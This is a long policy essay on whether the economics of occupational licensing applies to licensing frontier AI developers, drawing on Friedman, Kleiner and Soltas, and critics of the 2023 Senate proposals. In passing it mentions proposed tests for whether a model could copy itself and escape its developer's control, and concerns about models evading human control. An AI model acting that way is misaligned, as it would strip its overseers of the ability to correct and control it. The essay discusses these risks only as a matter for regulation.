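# The economists' critique of occupational licensing applied to licensing frontier AI developers

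## How occupational licensing restricts entry, and what has been measured

Occupational licensing makes it illegal to do a job without government permission. Economists from Milton Friedman to Morris Kleiner have argued that licensing workers such as doctors and barbers keeps out competitors and raises the incomes of people already in the trade. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two US senators proposed licences for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and critics argued that the companies already in the lead would profit.

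States issue most occupational licences in the United States. In a survey of the field for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2026), the economist Janna Johnson estimates that 30 million workers need one, over a fifth of the workforce, compared with about 5 percent in 1950. More than 800 occupations, from physicians to auctioneers, require a licence in at least one state. Applicants may have to complete a course of study, work under supervision or pass an exam, and often must do more than one of these. Such requirements are a barrier to entry, which is a cost or prohibition that falls more heavily on newcomers than on incumbents, the people already in the trade when the rule takes effect.

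### Three degrees of control

The ninth chapter of Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) already contains most of the critique. Friedman distinguished three degrees of control over an occupation. Under registration, people who want to do the work must put their names on an official list, and the state turns nobody away. Under certification, an agency vouches for the competence of those who pass a test, but others may lawfully do the same work without the certificate. Friedman gave the example of accountancy, where in most states anybody could be an accountant but only people who had passed the exam could use the title of certified public accountant. Under licensing, anyone who practises without permission can be fined or jailed.

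Friedman wanted separate justifications for registration, certification and licensing. Registering taxi drivers and displaying a number in every cab helps a robbed passenger to identify the driver. He found certification harder to defend because private bodies, from testing laboratories to universities, already supply it, though he granted that they may supply too little, since anyone who buys the information can pass it on for free. He saw some appeal in one argument for licensing, based on what he called neighbourhood effects. Economists now mostly call these externalities, meaning harms or benefits to people who are not party to a transaction. In his view, a bad physician who harms only the patient creates no such effect, because the two dealt with each other voluntarily. But a physician who mishandles a contagious patient may start an epidemic among people who never chose that physician.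 In that case everybody, perhaps even the physician and the patient, might agree to let only competent people practise.

The more common argument, that patients cannot judge physicians and need protection from their own ignorance, did not persuade him. He thought certification would supply the missing information, and a patient who still preferred an uncertified practitioner could not complain of having been misled. Certification also limits abuse. If certified practitioners set needlessly hard tests and their fees climb, customers can go to uncertified ones, an option that licensing removes.

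### Why producers organise, and how the doctors did it

Friedman argued that licensing spreads because practitioners pay more attention to it than their customers do. Barbers will travel to the state capital to testify about barbering, but their customers, who spend a small fraction of their income on haircuts, will not. The pressure for a licensing law therefore comes from the occupation, which then tends to run the system. Friedman cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's figure that 75 percent of licensing boards in the 1950s consisted entirely of practitioners. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, a chapter from the same period in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, describes a similar pattern, in which complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers. When a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, the usual term is regulatory capture, though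 the term is slightly inaccurate for a board that the industry controlled from the start.

He chose medicine as his main case because he thought the argument for licensing was strongest there. The American Medical Association, the physicians' professional body, could control the number of doctors through medical school admissions, without turning away trained doctors. Its Council on Medical Education and Hospitals approved medical schools, and almost every state licensed only graduates of approved schools. During the Depression the Council wrote to the schools saying they were admitting more students than they could properly train, and within a year or two every school cut its intake. After 1933 large numbers of physicians fled Germany and Austria, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained physicians to practice in the next five years than in the previous five.

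Friedman called the letter episode strong presumptive evidence, which seems about right, though schools might have shrunk in the Depression anyway. The refugee figure is harder to explain away, and so is the Association's recommendation that states require physicians to be citizens, which has no obvious connection to skill. Friedman thought most doctors sincerely wanted high standards but overlooked that a rule allowing only first-rate physicians leaves some patients with no physician.

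He argued that licensing also did harm beyond its effect on fees, because it let the profession hold back prepaid plans and group practice, which he regarded as experiments people should be free to try. Hospitals needed interns, interns needed approved hospitals, and the same Council approved the hospitals. He concluded that the states should abolish the medical licence and rely on liability for fraud and negligence, and on clinics with reputations to protect. His case rests on the quantity and quality of care that patients receive. It does not address harm to third parties, although he had earlier conceded the epidemic example.

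### Who gains and who pays

Suppose 1,000 practitioners each sell one hour of work for $50. A licensing requirement then cuts their number to 800, and the fee rises to $60.

- The 800 who remain each collect $10 more, or $8,000 together.
- Buyers pay that $8,000. They also give up 200 hours that were worth between $50 and $60 each to them. If demand falls in a straight line, those hours were worth $55 on average, $5 more than they used to cost, so buyers lose another $1,000. Their total loss is $9,000.

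Nobody receives the last $1,000. The 200 people who left the trade lose too, by however much they preferred it to their next-best job.

The $8,000 is rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a worker in the activity. Who keeps it depends on whether people already working must meet the new entry requirement. Licensing laws usually exempt them through a grandfathering clause. If newcomers must spend $10 on training for every hour they sell at $60, they are left with $50, which is what the job paid before. Only the grandfathered workers keep the extra $10. After they retire, buyers still pay $60, but the $8,000 is spent on training.

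Whether that money is wasted depends on the training. If it makes each hour worth $10 more to buyers, they will buy all 1,000 hours at $60, the newcomers will cover their costs, and nobody is worse off. If it makes each hour worth $15 more, buyers gain. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how a market can go wrong when buyers cannot tell good quality from bad, and Hayne Leland applied the idea to minimum quality standards in 1979. Buyers who cannot see which practitioners have trained will pay them all a fee that reflects average quality. A practitioner who trains bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the reward, so too few train, even where buyers would gladly pay for it. In theory, a licence that forces everyone to train can fix this. Friedman would reply that a certificate can do the same by making the training visible, which is a good reply where buyers read and trust certificates.

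### Wages, employment and the division of the loss

Kleiner, an economist at the University of Minnesota, and Alan Krueger carried out the first nationwide analysis of licensing, *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing*. It used a 2006 Gallup survey that asked workers whether their job required a government licence, and 29 percent said it did. Licensing was associated with about 15 percent higher wages, other things equal, which the National Bureau of Economic Research (2009) noted was about the same as the estimated effect of a union.

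*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) used a second survey, designed to measure licensing, and again found that 29 percent of workers were licensed. It found that 35 percent were either licensed or certified by government. It estimated the wage premium for licensing at about 18 percent, but the working-paper version had estimated 14 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain. Government certification had a much smaller effect on pay, which is more telling for Friedman's argument. One would expect this difference if certified workers must compete with uncertified ones while licensed workers are protected from such competition.

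These surveys compare people who hold licences with people who do not, and the two groups may differ in ways the surveys don't measure. People patient enough to finish a long course, for example, might have earned more even without a licence. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) partly addressed this problem by comparing whole occupations across states. They treated differences in state licensing rules as arbitrary, such as Minnesota licensing dental assistants when Wisconsin does not. Using census survey data on 624,723 workers in 483 occupations between 2015 and 2018, they calculated the share of licensed workers in each occupation in each state, then examined how wages and employment differed where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state.

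Kleiner and Soltas estimated that moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cut employment by 29 percent. Workers spent about 0.4 more years in school and entered the occupation later, with a delay much longer than the extra schooling. Kleiner and Soltas also estimated that the occupation's total surplus, the value that workers and customers together get from the trade in its services, fell by about 12 percent.

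Workers bore about 70 percent of that loss and consumers 30 percent. Higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of what the required training cost workers, while consumers' greater willingness to pay offset about 80 percent of the higher price. Very roughly, in the example above, $10 of compulsory training raises the fee by $6, leaving the newcomer $4 short, and buyers value the service $4.80 more, leaving them $1.20 short. Incumbents whom the law exempts gain because they charge the higher fee without paying for the training, but later entrants don't share that gain. Kleiner and Soltas point out that their result is therefore consistent with incumbents' support for licensing.

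The evidence on employment is the least certain. A Cato Institute brief on work by Peter Blair and Bobby Chung also reports a 17 to 27 percent fall in labour supply. But Nicholas Carollo, who compared states that adopted licensing early with states that adopted it late or never, found modest increases in employment, and wages only 4 percent higher after 25 years. Johnson thinks theory allows either result. If buyers value the licence enough, the higher fees they pay can attract more workers than the training deters. She adds that willingness to pay is an unreliable measure of quality, because consumers may pay more in the belief that a licence improves the service even when it does not.

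The 12 percent loss also applies more narrowly than its frequent use in argument suggests. Kleiner and Soltas could compare only occupations that some states license and others do not, which excludes medicine and law because every state licenses them. When they extrapolated from the pattern across occupations, they found that licensing would raise consumers' willingness to pay by 50 percent in universally licensed occupations, enough to make it beneficial there. They also assumed there were no externalities. Their example of an externality is a building site, where some of the danger falls on passers-by, so the client's willingness to pay for safety understates its value. The estimated net loss therefore leaves out externalities, the one justification for licensing that Friedman took seriously.

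### Why states adopt licensing

Friedman inferred the motive for licensing from who lobbied for it. Carollo, Hicks, Kleiner and colleagues (2025) tested that inference in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, using a database of state and federal rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020.

Much of what they found supports Friedman. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state would regulate an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a state professional association being founded. National associations made no direct difference. They also used the arrival of European immigrants, who settled in some places and trades more than others, as a source of new competition that local practitioners had not caused. Regulation became more likely where more competitors arrived. Friedman had predicted that members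 of a trade would push registration towards certification and certification towards licensing, and more than half of the certification and registration rules in these data eventually gave way to licensing, which states seldom repealed.

But the same data show that states were more likely to license occupations in which a mistake has serious consequences for the consumer, and tended to license them earlier. Over time, licensing spread to work where the safety argument is weaker. Carollo and colleagues conclude that public and private motives operated together, often in the same occupation. Their model shows how lobbying can push a rule past the point where it does good, even when some rule was worth having. The result on associations needs some caution, since practitioners may found an association because they expect a licensing bill to pass. The immigration result is harder to explain that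 way. Together, the results make it difficult to argue that licensing protects only the public or only practitioners' incomes.

### Quality and safety

If licensing raises fees, the case for it depends largely on whether it makes work better or safer, and the evidence that it does is thin. Quality is hard to observe, so researchers have looked for settings where someone records it. Chiara Farronato and colleagues used customer reviews from an online platform for home services. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses passengers' ratings and sensor data on driving to compare licensed with unlicensed drivers, both between New York City and New Jersey and in Houston before and after the city relaxed its rules. Uber sends whichever driver is near, so the match between passenger and driver is close to random, which makes the comparison possible. Hall and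 colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved the ride. The Houston drivers who started after deregulation were younger and less experienced than those already licensed, but drove just as well.

Johnson reports that nearly all such studies, including the one by Farronato and her co-authors, find little or no effect on measured quality. Blair and Fisher (2023), who also studied an online home-services market, found that licensing a task makes a customer's search less likely to end with a provider accepting the job. Experts they asked beforehand had predicted the opposite.

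It is less clear how much this counts against licensing in general. Customer reviews record whether a plumber was punctual and fixed the dripping tap, but not whether a faulty joint is letting dirty water back into the public supply. Preventing that contamination is a main reason for licensing plumbers. Similarly, a structural flaw in a building can stay hidden for decades. The studies also draw on occupations that some places leave unlicensed, where the safety case for licensing was probably weak to begin with. Older studies vary more in their findings. The Institute for Justice campaigns against much licensing, but its table of earlier studies, *Appendix C*, includes a mixed result for dentists and a positive one for real estate brokers.

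One study avoids both difficulties. American states began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and they kept good records of maternal deaths. Mark Anderson and co-authors found that the laws cut these deaths by around 8 percent and may have lowered infant mortality as well. As Johnson says, medicine has changed too much since then for the estimate to apply today. Still, in a service where bad work can kill and the outcome is easy to observe, licensing improved safety, as its defenders claim.

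Some defenders of licensing do not rest their case on averages. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), the law professor Rebecca Allensworth accepted that certification would suit court reporters, because the lawyers who hire them know what they are buying. But she disagreed with Friedman about people who cannot choose, such as a prisoner who must take whichever public defender arrives. Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, otherwise leaned towards certification but said he would want a licence for the ambulance crew that responds to a heart attack. Friedman's argument from voluntary exchange has little force in such cases. Licensing can also be defended on grounds of fairness. Many states bar people with felony convictions from holding a licence, so employers can infer that a licence holder has none. Blair and Chung found that licensing narrows the wage gap between Black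 and white men in states where employers may not ask about convictions directly. But other research that Johnson cites found that licensing lowers wages in similar unlicensed jobs, most of all for women and for Black and foreign-born Hispanic workers.

Allensworth supports licensing in principle, but after sitting through dozens of board meetings in Tennessee, she came to think the American system was broken. One board required drug and alcohol counsellors to complete 1,500 hours of supervised practice in the 1990s, later raised this to 3,000, and required 6,000 by the time she was observing. The veterinary board stopped a group of technicians from offering a pet-sitting service that would have included giving medicines at home, which owners were already doing themselves.

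Such disputes over who may do which task are one of the few ways to study licensing in medicine, because every state requires it. Some states let nurse practitioners, who hold advanced degrees and can treat common illnesses, work without a physician's supervision. In those states, routine check-ups for children have lower prices, and researchers have found no change in infant mortality. After a state makes this change, the nurses' wages rise and physicians' wages fall, roughly as Friedman would have predicted. Because the nurses all still hold licences, these findings don't show what would happen without licensing.

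## The 2023 proposals and the case critics made against them

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would adopt, Altman first proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

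Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold for needing a licence should be. Altman said the computing power used in training would be easiest to measure, but he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a licence. Altman told another senator that he wanted licensing for systems much more powerful than the models of the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, might therefore not have needed a licence.

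Altman was more tentative in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold. Licensing and registration are at opposite ends of Friedman's scale, since no one can be refused registration. His spoken proposal was plainly for licensing, and most critics responded to that version.

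Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, soon took a similar position. According to Axios, it wanted a new agency to license only "highly capable" models, and suggested using computing power as the test until people worked out how to measure capability. In *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason, the economist Bruce Yandle quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, comparing the licence to a driving licence. Drivers must prove that they can drive before they get one, and can lose it if they drive recklessly.

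A driving licence is a licence in Friedman's sense, but about the least restrictive kind. Anyone who passes the test gets one, and other drivers neither set the test nor earn more when someone fails. Smith's comparison therefore leaves out most of what economists dislike about occupational licensing. But it includes the justification Friedman took seriously, because a bad driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

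### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their own plan in September 2023. In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, they proposed an independent oversight body for companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit companies, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit capture. The plan reached further than Altman's because it covered a model already on the market and could apply to a small facial recognition company however little computing power it used.

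The senators put these ideas under the heading "Establish a Licensing Regime", but the text below it said that companies should "register" with the oversight body. They made the licence conditional on programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. They also wrote of "companies seeking licenses", so presumably some companies could fail to get one. That is more than registration in Friedman's sense. It would amount to licensing if a company without a licence broke the law by developing or releasing a model, but the senators didn't say whether it would.

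Hawley had told Axios in July that he had in mind something closer to a disclosure regime with "some guardrails", and that rules only the major companies could meet would defeat the purpose. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that, according to news reports, the framework was expected to become the basis of a bill. Such a bill would have had to settle the question. Neither the senators nor the companies proposed certification, under which a developer without the official mark could still release its model.

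### Warnings at the hearing

The objection that licensing would favour the leading companies came up at the hearing. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who supported licensing, warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead, and that the government should avoid burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one couldn't. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. Four months later he put his name to a framework that included both licensing and a right to sue.

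Not all the large companies wanted licensing. IBM's witness told the senators that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, and Axios reported that IBM later warned licensing would be "an enormous obstacle". Google also preferred to rely on existing agencies. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, because if licensing protected big incumbents, Google had about as much to gain from it as Microsoft did. But Google may just have hoped for lighter rules.

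### Compliance costs

In the week of the hearing, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* (2023). The group argued that compliance costs discourage entrepreneurs from entering a market, and that Altman could easily support licensing because OpenAI already had billions of dollars behind it. The argument depends on the cost being largely fixed. If a licence costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, that is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $20 million.

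Others made the same point about different newcomers. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the Washington Examiner that start-ups might lack the time or cash for the legal process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, called licensing a burden that "big players can easily meet". It thought smaller competitors and nonprofits would find the burden harder to meet, and that it could be prohibitive for independent open-source developers. The EFF's 2023 briefing for Congress, *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that a commission with licensing power would probably leave AI development to the largest technology companies.

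Licensing is also difficult for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a licence needs a holder who can answer for the model. People who worried about open models told Axios that such decentralised projects may have no such person. Stability AI, which released open models, said it could not know how everyone else would use them.

Altman's threshold seems to answer much of this for now, because a company that trains a model above the line is already spending heavily, but it may not keep doing so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated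 that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, had needed 384 chips for two months and cost less than $1 million to train.

As costs fall, smaller and smaller developers will cross a threshold based on capabilities, the kind Altman preferred, and the fixed cost will start to matter. A threshold based on computing power would keep small developers exempt, but it would also exempt their increasingly capable models. The government could keep lowering that threshold, but it would then cover small developers again. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would help for a few years at most before there were too many developers to police.

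Americans for Prosperity also noted that exempting smaller companies gives a promising start-up a reason to stay below the size at which the duty begins. This would apply even to the plan from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* describes and which would require only dominant platforms to have a licence. Most of the burden would fall on incumbents, the reverse of what the critics feared, but a growing company would still face a jump in costs as it became dominant.

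### Raising rivals' costs

On the day of the hearing, the economist Lynne Kiesling argued in *ShackledAI*, a post on her blog Knowledge Problem, that a rule can help an incumbent even when the incumbent has to obey it. She drew on a 1983 article by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman about firms that gain by raising their competitors' costs.

Suppose a testing rule adds $1 a month to an incumbent's cost of serving a customer and $5 to a rival's. The rival raises its price by $3 and absorbs the rest. The incumbent can also raise its price by $3 and earn $2 more per customer, or hold its price and take the rival's customers. Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a better strategy than predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take losses first, and it profits even if the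 rivals stay in business.

Kiesling suggested that OpenAI had reason to recommend tests it was already running. Altman told the senators in written testimony that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, with outside experts probing it for dangerous behaviour. A law requiring such work would have cost OpenAI little extra. A company already doing the work gains much as a worker does when a grandfathering clause exempts them from new training.

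A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and Altman told the senators that he held no equity in the company. Kiesling replied that an organisation that doesn't maximise profit may still want to maximise its market share. That is reasonable, but it shows only that OpenAI could have gained from regulation. It is weak evidence about why Altman asked for regulation, since a company that sincerely thought testing necessary would also have been testing already.

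### Investors and acquisitions

The economist Joshua Gans wrote the day after the hearing that investors in start-ups would have to allow for licensing delays and for the chance of refusal, under criteria that incumbents had helped to write. RealClearBooks' *AI's Future* (2023) also warned that investors would hesitate to back companies that might not get a licence. Gans added that a start-up that did succeed could either apply for a licence or sell itself to a company that already had one.

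Suppose a start-up's model would be worth $100 million with a licence and nothing without one, and investors put the chance of getting a licence at 60 percent. The project is worth $60 million to them, less the cost of any delay. If the model costs $70 million to build, they won't fund it. If it costs $50 million, they may, but the owners will be tempted by any offer much above $60 million. A licensed incumbent could buy the model for $65 million when it would be worth $100 million to the incumbent.

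The bargain is this good only if the company holds the licence. If each model needs its own permission, which is closer to what Altman's tests implied, the buyer also risks being refused, though its experience with the regulator should improve the odds of approval.

Gans compared the likely result to biotechnology, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new drugs and large pharmaceutical companies buy many of the firms that discover them. The comparison supports his point about acquisitions better than his point about funding. Biotechnology start-ups raise a lot of money despite needing FDA approval for their drugs, partly because investors expect a large company to buy them. Licensing might therefore leave plenty of AI start-ups but few that grow into independent competitors.

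Gans preferred registration, with liability for actual harm, which is close to what Friedman wanted for medicine. At the hearing, Marcus objected to Hawley's version of this idea, saying that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and rents

Yandle developed his explanation of who supports regulation decades ago, from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from a day without legal competition. Yandle argues that regulation lasts especially well when it has both moral and self-interested supporters. In Reason, he cast warnings about AI in the Baptists' role and companies that might gain from a sheltered market as potential bootleggers. The warnings included a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and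 nuclear war. Altman signed the statement and runs one of the companies, so he could fit both roles, though Yandle allowed that Altman's appeal might be altruistic.

The pattern helps explain how a bad rule could pass, but good rules can have the same two kinds of supporter. Carollo and colleagues found such mixed motives behind occupational licensing. A supporter's financial interest in a rule therefore does not settle whether the moral case for it is right. Yandle also counted Google among the companies that heard the "altar call", but the remarks he quotes from Google support regulation in general and do not mention a licence.

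His larger worry was about regulators and companies working together continuously. In a regulatory "sandbox", where companies try out new products under supervision, they could learn what their competitors were developing, and he expected them to behave more like a cartel. He thought fixed rules would have their own problems but leave companies freer to respond to the market.

Samuel Crombie, a former Microsoft product manager, and Jack Nicastro, of the Foundation for Economic Education, asked on the economics website Econlib where OpenAI's profits would come from. They argued that a company can keep its margins high by improving its product faster than its rivals or by getting the government to reduce the number of rivals. Either way, customers may pay more than the product costs to supply, but innovation also creates value. Crombie and Nicastro thought that exclusion only destroys it. The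 income from excluding rivals is what economists call rent when they write about licensed trades.

Crombie and Nicastro wrote that the capital needed to enter the market makes entry difficult and that regulatory capture makes it "virtually impossible". Their point about capital weakens their point about capture. Altman told the senators that only a small number of companies would be able to train the most advanced models "just because of the resources required". If he was right, a licence for those models would exclude few companies that could otherwise have competed, at least until costs fell. Crombie and Nicastro's claim that exclusion destroys value also assumes, without saying so, that the licence prevents no harm. Kleiner and Soltas explicitly stated a similar assumption about harm to third parties.

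### Discretion and safety

Some critics worried less about the cost of applying for a licence than about the agency's power to refuse one. Americans for Prosperity argued that the government could use licences to make companies follow its preferred course. It asked whether TUSK, a conservative search engine with its own chatbot, would get one. EFF compared controlling access to AI tools with controlling printing presses, and warned that policing software development might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. On this argument, a small company could lose out even if applying cost nothing. The argument is strongest against an agency with broad discretion, and weaker against one that applies a published test, such as whether a model helps users make biological weapons.

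Narayanan and Kapoor thought that restricting entry could make AI less safe by concentrating the market. If thousands of applications run on the same model, a single security flaw exposes all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, someone whom it wrongly rejects for one job may be rejected for every other. They also saw the campaign for licences as regulatory capture already under way, because its success would let the companies dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise.

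### Which economists the critics relied on

The standard theory of capture comes from George Stigler, Friedman's colleague at the University of Chicago, who published "The Theory of Economic Regulation" in 1971. Stigler treated regulation as something industries seek, much as they might seek a subsidy. Politicians can protect an industry from new competitors in return for votes and money. Members of the industry, like Friedman's barbers, have far more reason to organise than their customers do. Stigler therefore expected regulation, as a rule, to serve the industry it covers. He tested this partly on occupational licensing, by examining whether occupations with more political influence obtained licensing laws sooner.

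The critics of AI licensing seldom cited this literature. Kiesling, Gans, Yandle, Crombie and Nicastro, Americans for Prosperity, and EFF did not mention Friedman, Kleiner or Stigler in these articles. Kiesling relied on research about competition between firms, and Yandle on his own theory. Crombie and Nicastro quoted the economist Don Lavoie, who had described central planning as a way for leading firms to protect themselves from competition. Several of the critics used the idea of capture without naming a source.

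Two critics did mention occupational licensing. After Altman's testimony, Patrick Hedger of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns against government spending, tweeted that "another stupid occupational license just dropped", according to Mammoth Times' *Should AI development require a license*. David Pearce, who has a master's degree in economics and has worked for regulatory agencies in Louisiana, made the comparison in August 2026 in the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman got caught trespassing. His defense? 'Please give me a monopoly'*. He named Stigler and James Buchanan, who won a Nobel Prize for public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests as companies do. He listed state occupational licensing among rules that keep out competition, along with doctors' and medical schools' control over the number of doctors. Control over the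 number of doctors was also Friedman's main case in 1962, though Pearce did not name him. Pearce was answering a different proposal, Altman's suggestion in 2026 that AI development might have to slow down.

The critics therefore based their prediction on incentives, not on the measurements that Kleiner and others had made. They had no measurements of AI licensing, because no such licence existed. The studies that Kiesling cited concern Standard Oil in the 1870s, technical standards and patents. Kleiner's findings could support the prediction only if a licence for an AI developer works enough like a licence for a worker.

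## Where a developer's licence resembles a worker's licence and where it does not

### Harm to other people

Most occupational licences protect customers, but people who want to license AI developers mostly worry about harm to people other than the customer. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), two months after Altman's testimony. They were concerned about general-purpose models that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, cause a catastrophic cyberattack or evade human control. The victims would not have bought the model or accepted its risks, so the case falls under the exception Friedman made for epidemics.

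Workers can also harm people other than their customers. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2023) points out in *Setting a Higher Bar* that a city may commission a bridge, but its citizens suffer if the bridge falls. Still, harm to outsiders is only an occasional reason for licensing workers, while it is the main reason for licensing AI developers. Kleiner and Soltas assumed there was no such harm, so their figure of a 12 percent loss can't be applied to AI.

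Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that apply before anything goes wrong, because some damage would be too great to repair. Developers may not know what a new model can do, and users find ways round its safeguards. Copies can also spread, as they did after Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA in February 2023 and users posted it on several websites within a week. Since thieves can take a model before its release, the proposal covered licences for development as well as for release. Anderljung and colleagues reserved these licences for the most dangerous models, and they thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

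Some of these authors had an interest in the outcome because they worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. But they conceded to the critics that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and they wanted subsidies for smaller developers and public powers to stop companies from abusing market dominance.

The existence of an externality does not show that a licence would reduce it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues asked whether obeying each proposed rule would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. In one widely reported exercise, students at MIT used chatbots to learn how someone might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more good. Models have become far more capable since then, so the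 Wikipedia comparison is weak evidence about the risk today. The test behind the comparison is still fair, and Anderljung and colleagues accept it, counting a capability as dangerous only if access to it makes harm more likely than it would otherwise be.

A licence also needs an exam that can detect the danger. A plumbing exam tests the skills a plumber uses. Car makers' crash tests imitate common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no single use to imitate, as Guha and colleagues note. Developers also update their models often, and a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. Gregory Smith supports licensing in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), but he wrote that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy and that leading developers were still discovering safety problems after release. If the AI exam misses the danger, the public pays for licensing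 without being protected.

### What a licence adds to the cost of entry

The compulsory course is a large part of what it costs a barber to start work, whereas an AI developer must spend heavily with or without a licence. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, security and legal work. That would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. Requiring a licence only for runs above $100 million would exempt the smaller run and add little to the cost of the larger one.

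That result may not last. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given capability halves every eight months. Suppose Congress requires a licence for any model as capable as today's $1 billion one. At that rate, such a model would cost $62.5 million to train after 32 months, and the same licence would add 32 percent to that cost. Eight months later it would add 64 percent.

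Congress could instead raise the threshold as the best models improve, but exempting models that once needed a licence makes sense only if society has built defences against them in the meantime. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggest holding back the open release of dangerous models until it is safe, much as security researchers don't disclose a software flaw until the company has a fix.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) would regulate the leading companies as a whole rather than particular models. He notes that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from a later stage of training that the thresholds' designers had not anticipated.

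Altman's point that only a few companies can afford the most advanced models is therefore true but incomplete. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research that made the training cheap, but a $20 million licence would still have cost almost four times as much as the training. Goldstein and Salib argue that such followers, typically about six months behind, keep the leaders' prices down. A badly placed licensing threshold would harm these followers most.

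Subsidies could offset this. If taxpayers paid $19 million of the smaller developer's $20 million licensing cost, the licence would add 2 percent to its costs too.

Delay, unlike cost, could hurt the leading developer more than its followers. The Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018, according to Guha and colleagues, and a review that long would use up a six-month lead. Exempting existing models would also be worth less than exempting existing workers, because a grandfathered barber can use the exemption for a whole career, while an exempt model is soon out of date.

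### How far a licence reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that malicious developers would train models without a licence. A government could make data centres report their largest customers, but as training got cheaper, the government would have to monitor smaller and smaller customers and persuade other countries to do the same.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, compared enforcing an AI licence to policing pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The FCC tracks illegal stations with direction-finding vehicles, and once closed one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. It can trace a pirate station because the station broadcasts, but someone running a downloaded model sends out no such signal. Training a new frontier model is easier to detect because it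 still takes an enormous data centre. A licence could therefore control who trains the best models in the United States much better than who runs older ones.

Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that the greater danger was that licensing would work. Because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, he argued, the public would get only a restricted service such as a chatbot, while a few companies kept the full model. Their staff could study it, alter it and use it to build the next one sooner. Their lead would grow, and the officials supervising them would know less and less by comparison. Occupational licensing has no real equivalent, since a barber's licence doesn't give the barber a growing lead over everyone else. But the followers that Goldstein and Salib describe were keeping up when there was no licensing law, so Howard's prediction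 depends on how many of them a licensing requirement would stop.

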